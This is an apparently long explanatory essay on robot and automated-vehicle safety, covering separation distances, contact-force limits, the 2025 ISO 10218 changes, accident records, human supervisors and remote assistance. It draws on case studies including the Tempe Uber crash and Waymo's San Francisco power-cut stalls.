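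Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes evenly over 0.3 s.

- S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- S_s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

These add up to 0.89 m before the intrusion and measurement allowances, which can be large. If a scanner near the floor detects only legs, a worker's outstretched hand may be most of an arm's length closer to the robot than their legs.

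The person's own walking accounts for more than two thirds of the 0.89 m, so the result is sensitive to anything that lengthens the stop. The same arithmetic gives these distances when one condition changes:

| Change | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.49 m |
| Sensors and logic take 0.1 s longer | 1.15 m |
| Worn brakes take 0.5 s to stop the arm | 1.31 m |
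| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.45 m |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the required safety distance by 0.40 m, of which 0.24 m comes from the person having less time to walk. Worn brakes lengthen that distance, and the wear may go unnoticed during normal production. OSHA recommends that owners keep checking the robot's stopping performance and safety distances after installation. Even when the equipment works perfectly, a worker who runs rather than walks could reach the arm before it stops.

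### When the robot may touch a person

It is impractical for a robot to stay a metre away from a worker if the two pass parts back and forth. Power and force limiting allows contact, but the robot must keep it too gentle to injure the worker. ISO 10218-2 also covers hand-guided control, in which a worker leads the arm directly.

IBF Solutions distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the arm pushes a body part that is free to move. The standard limits both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter for broad contact with a padded arm, and pressure limits for contact with the edges of tools and workpieces. For example, 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force through a metal edge of half a square centimetre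 produces 200 newtons per square centimetre.

For a free collision, a simple model treats the body part as a spring between two masses. The peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the speed of approach and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ follows from 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. Take 10 kg for the moving part of the arm, 40 kg for a torso and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, all illustrative figures. The peak force is then about 112 newtons at 0.25 m/s and 224 newtons at 0.5 m/s. Force rises in proportion to speed, so an engineer whose design exceeds the limit can slow the arm, lighten it or add padding, which lowers k.

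The model does not apply to a clamped hand, because the motors can keep pushing after the first impact. Engineers have to limit the motor force as well, or shape the cell so that the arm cannot trap anything. They also have to recheck the contact whenever someone changes the gripper or the workpiece. OSHA warns that even a robot with a 3-kilogram payload can do very dangerous work.

### What changed in 2025

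Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, safety-related control functions generally had to meet PL d with a category 3 architecture. The 2025 edition largely drops this requirement. For each function, the designer can accept the default level from the annex or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions notes that the risk assessment option requires more documentation.

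The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots reasonably judged to pose no significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only PL b. The vast majority of robots are in Class II. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, lists a test for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot. The test measures the arm alone, so the designer of the cell still has to consider any blade or hot part the arm carries. The summary also lists new cybersecurity requirements, which affect safety functions because an intruder could change a speed limit or a scanner zone.

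The benefit of the more flexible rules is that a small, weak arm no longer has to meet the same fixed level as one that lifts car bodies. They also leave more to the designer's judgement. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, Markus Winter describes alternatives to PL d with category 3. One was a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ together with SIL 2, the grade in IEC 62061 that corresponds to PL d. This option did not require a second channel, and Winter asks whether single-channel safety systems will follow. KEBA sells safety controls, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

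The two-channel gate stop, with a PFH of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, would meet the PFH limit. One channel alone has a PFH of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, which would have to fall by a factor of about 2.5. Even then, a single undetected fault could disable the stop. Category 3 requires the stop to keep working despite such a fault, whereas the PFH limit requires only that such faults be rare. Showing that they are rare depends much more on accurate component data than showing that the stop can survive one.

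### What accident records show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found them in a national census of deaths at work. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched its incident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and read the matches.

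Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%). In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, a robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance was mentioned in 24 descriptions. Of the 17 that specified the type of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne believes his search may have missed deaths, and he treats the maintenance count as a lower bound because many early descriptions were brief. The share of cases mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first 13 years to 73% in the last 13, but better record-keeping may explain part of that rise.

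Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports that employers had sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A scanner that tracks a worker's legs would not detect a finger in the gripper. They also ask for more structured and detailed reports, since the short descriptions limit what anyone can learn about causes.

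Milder injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week away from work. Fixed-base robots accounted for 87% of the claims. In 55% of claims, the description did not include whether the robot was in a cage, so the data provide little evidence about how well cages work.

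None of these studies gives a risk rate, because they count injuries without measuring exposure, such as the hours that people spend within reach of a robot. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of his study period and 22 in the second, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. These figures can't establish whether each robot became safer, because worldwide installations do not measure how many robots were running in American factories or how long people spent beside them. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but fewer hours of work near robots would also reduce claims.

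The lack of exposure data matters just as much for maintenance. Layne counted 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 others. If maintenance took up 5% of the hours that American workers spent near robots, an hour of maintenance would have been about 27 times as deadly as any other hour near robots. If it took up half the hours, maintenance would have been only 1.4 times as deadly. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the death counts are consistent with either.

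The Korean study *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* comes closer to giving an accident rate. It reports 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them (96%) in manufacturing, and cites a figure that manufacturing uses 89% of industrial robots. Accidents are therefore somewhat more concentrated in manufacturing than robots are, but a count of robots doesn't account for how long each one runs or how close people come to it.

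The American studies do not compare scripted and learned control either. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which usually follow scripts and are the kind that engineers consider easiest to check. This is weak evidence against scripts, because almost every robot in those years was a traditional one and there is no comparable record for learned controllers.

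The records are more useful for showing how people come to be near the arm. Workers enter the cell to clear a jam or clean a sensor, often while the robot still has power and is waiting for a signal to continue. In one of OSHA's examples, a worker entered the cell during automatic operation and the back of the arm pinned him against a post. One possible cause was a perimeter guard that let people in without triggering a protective stop. In another example, a colleague accidentally switched on the power while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A safety case limited to normal production would omit both situations.

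For traditional robots, Layne mainly recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and, for non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking it off. The lock prevents both the program and a colleague at the switch from starting the robot. It would not have prevented every injury in Ohio, where 202 claims involved an unpowered robot and 222 involved overexertion, such as lifting robot parts. Workers also cannot lock off the power when fault-finding requires the arm to move, so they have to rely on the enabling device and reduced speed for protection. The lock helps only if the worker fits it, and OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of hazards because people rushing to restart production may skip the shutdown steps.

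## The on-site supervisor as a safety measure

A supervisor who stands at the bin with a stop button is a safety measure, so the safety case has to cover the supervisor's job in as much detail as the switches and contactors of the gate stop. For this measure to work, the supervisor must notice that something is going wrong, understand what it means, decide to step in and press the button, and the robot must then stop before it injures anyone.

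Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. All five succeed in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵), so even a supervisor this reliable would fail to prevent about one dangerous action in ten. In practice, the steps also affect one another, because a supervisor who notices a problem late has less time to think.

### How far the machine travels in the meantime

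The table assumes that an alert supervisor presses the button or brake pedal 2.5 seconds after the first visible sign of danger. The machine keeps moving during that time and travels further while braking. The table also assumes that the arm brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier separation example, and that the car brakes as hard as a dry road allows.

| Machine | Distance travelled before it stands still |
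|---|---|
| Arm at 0.25 m/s (the limit for teaching) | 0.7 m |
| Arm at 0.5 m/s | 1.3 m |
| Arm at 1.0 m/s | 2.7 m |
| Car at 44 mph | 71 m |

With the slowest arm, the supervisor can protect a packer who is a metre away. At 1.0 m/s, the supervisor would have to see the danger coming from 2.7 metres away, which is further than many small arms can reach. The sensors in the separation example reacted in a tenth of a second, so they are better suited to sudden hazards. A supervisor is more useful against hazards that build up slowly, such as a stack of cartons that leans a little further with each pick.

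The car's speed and braking rate come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An attentive driver would normally have seen the pedestrian as the car came out of a bend, about 74 metres from the point of impact. On the assumptions in the table, that driver would have stopped three metres short of that point.

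### Putting a number on a person

Safety engineers describe a person's reliability with a human error probability, the share of occasions on which someone fails at a task. One way to estimate it is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. The assessor starts with a basic probability for that kind of task and adjusts it for conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure or unfamiliarity:

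P = P₀ × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

P₀ is the basic probability. Each m is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and each a is the assessor's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that condition applies. In an invented example, the basic probability is 0.02 and time pressure can multiply errors by up to 9. If the assessor thinks time pressure applies at half strength, the result is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. At quarter strength it is 0.06, and at full strength it is 0.18, three times as high. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that such methods need expert use and are prone to user error.

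Chemical plants and refineries have long relied on people in this way. When an alarm sounds, for example, an operator closes a valve. For a well-designed system, HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical probability that the operator fails to take the right action. A probability of 0.01 may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continuing checks that these arrangements work.

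The amount of risk reduction an engineer claims for the operator also determines how much evidence the plant needs. If the alarm and the operator together reduce the risk by a factor of 10 or less, HSE treats them as a low-integrity function. Above 10, everything from the sensor to the operator to the valve counts as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that also guided the project at GSI. A factor of 10 is therefore the most a plant can claim without meeting that standard, not an absolute limit on what a person can do.

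EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of industrial equipment users, sets conditions for safety alarms. According to a summary by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the alarm system must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 1 or 2 and be independent of the ordinary process controls. Each alarm must stay in view while it is active and have a simple, fixed written response that the operator has practised. The plant must also state and verify the operator's expected workload and performance. HSE's summary predates the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

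A supervisor watching a robot arm for anything unusual meets few of these conditions. No alarm sounds when the arm starts to go wrong, and no one can write a fixed response to a problem that hasn't been identified in advance. Even the typical figure of 0.1 is therefore optimistic for a supervisor without alarms.

Suppose a robot takes one dangerous action every 100 hours and the supervisor catches nine in ten. The supervisor then misses one dangerous action per 1,000 hours. If the target is one per million hours, that rate is 1,000 times too high. The table shows what it would take to meet the target.

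| Dangerous actions by the robot | Share the supervisor misses | Actions that get through | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 times too many |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 100 times too many |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million hours | Meets it |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 1 per million hours | Meets it |

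The third row requires a supervisor 100 times more reliable than HSE's best case, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from the robot. In the last row, the robot takes one dangerous action per 100,000 hours, which is also the lowest failure rate HSE lets engineers claim for a control system not built to safety standards. On these figures, an ordinary controller and an ordinary supervisor can together only just reach the target.

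However, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would then take one dangerous action in 50 years. Most of its supervisors would never see one, but the last row assumes that they would still catch nine in ten.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that assumption is doubtful. Writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust human operators still leave them the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. The operator therefore keeps the rare, difficult cases and loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

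Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but after a long time only watching, may overshoot and correct repeatedly like a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. An operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

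The operator may also not know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in a few seconds has very little information to act on.

Bainbridge's argument about lack of practice matters less for stopping a robot arm, because pressing a stop button takes little skill and she advised making shutdown automatic wherever that is simple and cheap. It applies better after the stop, when someone has to free a crushed carton, move the arm off a trapped hand or decide whether it is safe to restart. Many of the deaths in Layne's American records occurred during jobs of this kind, although his data do not show whether lack of practice contributed.

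In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments published by Mackworth in 1950 and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This limit applies directly to the on-site supervisor. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

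Later research supports the general point. The NTSB reviewed work on automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring by people who have come to rely on an automatic system. Researchers had found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation accidents. Complacency was weaker in simple tasks, and people were worse at detecting failures when they were rare. The board concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for faults.

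An engineer improving the robot therefore cannot treat the supervisor's miss rate as fixed. Suppose better engineering cuts dangerous actions from one per 100 hours to one per 1,000, but the supervisor, with less to catch, now misses half of them instead of a tenth. The rate of dangerous actions that get through falls from one per 1,000 hours to one per 2,000, so the whole arrangement is only twice as safe even though the robot is ten times safer. The one-half is invented, because the research summaries from Bainbridge and the NTSB give no detection rates to use instead.

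*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating variation in human performance mainly as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt them to circumstances. At the bin, the supervisor might notice hazards missing from the hazard list, such as a burning smell or a visitor wandering towards the cell. An error probability covers only failures at a defined task, so it leaves out this contribution. But a safety case needs a number or some other evidence that others can check, and both are hard to produce for hazards nobody has foreseen.

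### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Behind the wheel sat an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

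| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
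| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

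Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay rule because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. No alert sounded when the delay began. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it would only make the impact less severe. This part of the failure could occur just as easily in a scripted robot if an engineer programmed it to wait for the operator.

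The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance, so the company had no warning from her record. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

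About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. One response is weak evidence, but it suggests that she could react to a clear signal while distracted. However, the system first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate warning would have come too late for a three-second response.

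The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off during autonomous driving because its radar and that of Uber's own system could interfere. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

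A safety case that listed "trained operator ready to intervene" would have described this car accurately. To support a claim about risk, it would also have needed evidence that operators were watching, which Uber could have collected with the cameras it already had. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

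### Ways to make supervision more reliable

In *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, Brown (2026) argues that all safety-critical systems need human oversight and blames the Tempe crash on a design that used the human as passive backup. She recommends that a person make the decisions in high-risk tasks and monitor lower-risk ones with the power to veto. Although this is an opinion piece and not a study, the distinction is useful because the two arrangements fail differently.

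When a person has to approve each movement, a lapse in attention only stops production, and the supervisor can take as long as the decision needs. However, approval invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Approval also covers only what the supervisor can see at that moment. If the packer reaches into the bin just after the supervisor presses the button, the arm still needs a sensor to stop it. Checking can also make performance worse. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, which Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

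Slower operation gives a supervisor who is watching more time to react. After the crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With the same 2.5-second reaction and the same brakes as before, a car at 25 mph stops in about 35 metres, half the distance it needs at 44 mph. The supervisor doesn't have to become more attentive for this to help, but still has to be watching the road.

Better alerts help only if the machine detects the problem early enough, and too many alerts can hide an important one. HSE asks plants to prevent alarm floods and to measure how often alarms sound and how quickly operators respond. Uber had delayed braking because it feared false alarms. After removing the delay, the company reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph, but that does not show what would happen at 45 mph.

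Rotation and practice address boredom and fading skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly take manual control in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. She added that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training for these has to teach general strategies. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, down from the ten hours of driving it had previously allowed. The new limit was still eight times the half-hour that Bainbridge took from the vigilance research.

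Uber also went back to two operators and installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away for several seconds, immediately alerted the driver, and sent a report to a supervisor. A second person adds less protection when the same thing, such as glare or a shared assumption, misleads both people. If each person misses one danger in ten and their misses are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If a tenth of each person's misses come from shared causes, the formula for the two-channel gate stop gives (0.9 × 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018, or about one in 55. Intervention can also cause harm. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

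The NTSB reports several tests of measures that might have prevented the Tempe crash, all of which tested the vehicle or its software. Volvo simulated its emergency braking for 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the model of car involved in the crash on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's simulation showed that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

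The NTSB reports that Uber adopted a second operator, attention cameras and shorter shifts, but gives no measurements of how well operators performed afterward. It says only that the second operator and the attention monitoring begin to address the problems of oversight. The best-supported lesson of the crash is therefore to keep an automatic safeguard running alongside the supervisor.

### Surgeons who stay in control

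In orthopaedic surgery and neurosurgery, most robots assist a surgeon who remains in control throughout. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou et al., 2026) describes systems that steady the surgeon's hand, position instruments precisely or keep a tool out of a forbidden region. When AI software suggests a plan, the surgeon usually has to turn it into commands for the robot. Working this way avoids two of the problems Bainbridge identified, because the surgeon does not spend hours waiting for a rare fault and gets practice in every operation.

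The surgeon still depends on what the robot's software displays. Before an operation, the system aligns its coordinates with the patient's body, a step called registration. If the alignment is off by a few millimetres, the forbidden region is in the wrong place, and the robot can guide an instrument to the wrong spot. Current robots typically carry out the plan without an independent check of registration. An automated check that Varnavas and colleagues published in 2015 failed in over 6% of cases.

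In a 2023 experiment on robotic spine surgery, Cho and colleagues had already tested whether people could do the checking instead. Participants looked at visualisations of how well two-dimensional images lined up with a three-dimensional model. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on. A 2025 experiment on the pelvis gave similar results. The review does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so an engineer cannot calculate an error probability from these findings. They suggest that a person can pay full attention to the right picture and still approve a bad alignment. The display affects accuracy, since other researchers improved it with augmented-reality views when both sets of data were three-dimensional.

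Cho and colleagues expect surgical robots to do more of each procedure alone, with the surgeon watching and intervening when necessary. The surgeon would then have the same trouble staying attentive and in practice as the supervisor at the bin. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than a dropped carton, which a worker can often pick up, because stopping the robot after a wrong cut does not restore the bone it has removed.

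## Supervising robots from a distance

The surgeon and the supervisor at the bin both work within sight of the machine. A supervisor in another building can serve many robots at any hour, but sees less of each one, sees it after a delay, may lose the connection, and may be busy with one robot when another needs help. Most of the public evidence on these problems comes from driverless cars in the United States. These cars run far more complex software than a picking arm, but they get help in much the same way as the warehouse robots described earlier, by sending questions to a remote worker.

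### What a remote person can see and do

A remote supervisor knows only what the robot's cameras, microphones and other sensors transmit. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes passengers who fall asleep in driverless taxis and do not respond when a remote assistant speaks to them through the car's speakers. A human driver could shake them awake, but the remote assistant often has to call an ambulance. Dispatchers in Austin, Texas, treat the call as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. Austin recorded 99 such calls in the first nine months of Waymo's driverless taxi service there, and only about 3% ended with a trip to hospital.

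An overhead camera at the bin might show the carton but not a person's fingers underneath it. A safety case for remote supervision therefore has to include hazards the cameras cannot show and explain how else people will be protected from them.

The effects of distance also depend on the person's job. In remote assistance, the robot still controls its own motion, so a late answer usually just delays the robot. In teleoperation, the person controls the motion, so images and commands must arrive steadily and without much delay, and a late command can make the robot hit something.

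In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff can only give its driverless trucks information or advice. Tesla describes direct control as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. Both companies therefore confine direct remote control to low speeds, where a late command does little harm.

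### What delay does

Suppose a signal takes 150 milliseconds to travel from a car to its remote driver and another 150 to travel back. Even if the driver reacted instantly, the car would respond 0.3 seconds after the event. In that time it would travel 4 metres at 30 mph, or 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The delay adds little to the 2.5 seconds that an alert supervisor was assumed to need in the stopping-distance examples.

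Delay causes more trouble when a remote driver has to steer continuously. The driver turns the wheel, sees no change and turns it further. By the time the video shows the turn, the car has turned too far, and the driver overcorrects. Someone guiding a robot gripper can avoid this by making a small movement and waiting to see the result, but this is slow and does not help if the surroundings change during the wait.

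There is little evidence for a specific limit on delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites a 2019 conference paper for the claim that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The report does not specify the speed, the driving task, or whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. According to the report, no research or federal standard has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

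The report gives these one-way delays. A dash means that it gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

These figures come from a political office's report, which relies on what the companies chose to tell it rather than on independent measurements. They are hard to compare because Waymo's are medians while May Mobility gave a general range. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey is also preparing legislation on the subject.

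Waymo's transmission times leave out most of the wait for remote assistance. Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request. Waymo answered with the transmission time, and said separately that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If an answer takes five seconds, cutting the delay from 250 to 150 milliseconds each way saves 0.2 seconds, or 4%. Having someone free to answer matters much more.

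That depends on how often the vehicles request help, and all seven companies declined to say how often staff intervene. Motional came closest to answering, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The cars now request help for different reasons, but the number of requests could still have risen.

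### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can serve. If a robot works independently for an average time N and then needs help for an average time H, it takes up H of the person's time in every cycle of N + H. A person who is never idle can therefore serve

fan-out = (N + H) / H = N/H + 1

Suppose each robot needs 30 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of independent operation. N is then 1,200 seconds and H is 30 seconds, so the fan-out is 41, or about 40 robots.

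This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot's request arrives just as the person finishes with the previous one. If 13 of the 40 robots send requests at once, the last waits six minutes while the person handles the other 12 at 30 seconds each. The average wait among the 13 is three minutes.

Waits build up even without such a coincidence. If working times and help times vary randomly as the simplest queueing model assumes, a robot in the group of 40 waits on average just over two minutes for its 30 seconds of help. With 20 robots, the average wait falls to about 23 seconds, but the person is idle about half the time. Keeping remote staff fully occupied therefore means long waits for the robots.

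Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. That ratio includes vehicles that would have been parked or charging. Agents work as a pool rather than each looking after a fixed group of cars. The next suitable agent takes each request, so a quiet minute in one city can offset a busy one in another.

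The same figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents had at most about 106 seconds per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests. This average does not measure how much help the cars needed during the busiest hour.

Waymo appears not to have published a staffing figure since February's, although its service has kept growing. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo reached about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, close to the February total for all six cities. If each car now sends fewer requests for help, as Waymo says, the same staff could cover more rides, but outsiders cannot check this without the number of requests.

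### When many cars ask at once

A pool of remote agents copes well with requests that arrive independently, but a single event can prompt many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, so the outage could trigger requests from hundreds of cars.

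In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that day. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the same event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count each stop as a separate car.

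Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power cut. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Once many cars depended on the same staff, the requests led to blocked roads.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two overlap, because the rule for when a car asks for help is part of the software and determines how much work reaches the staff. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, adds that some stalled cars were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order may therefore tell a car to proceed when it cannot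 move until another car leaves. Someone has to see the whole street to work out which car should go first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue because the cars handle more dark signals without confirmation, so the safety case needs better evidence that they do so correctly.

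### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

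Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash. When the NTSB published its preliminary account in March 2026, it had not yet determined the cause.

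The car had correctly stopped and could safely wait there until a person answered its question. The answer outweighed the car's uncertainty and removed its reason to wait, so asking for help led the car to make an error after it had stopped cautiously.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice conflicts with something the vehicle can detect. If a cyclist rides into a path the agent has suggested, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, however, the car requested help with something it could not determine reliably, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

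Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second would matter little while the bus was still stopped with its stop arms extended. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered carelessly, but the published facts do not show which.

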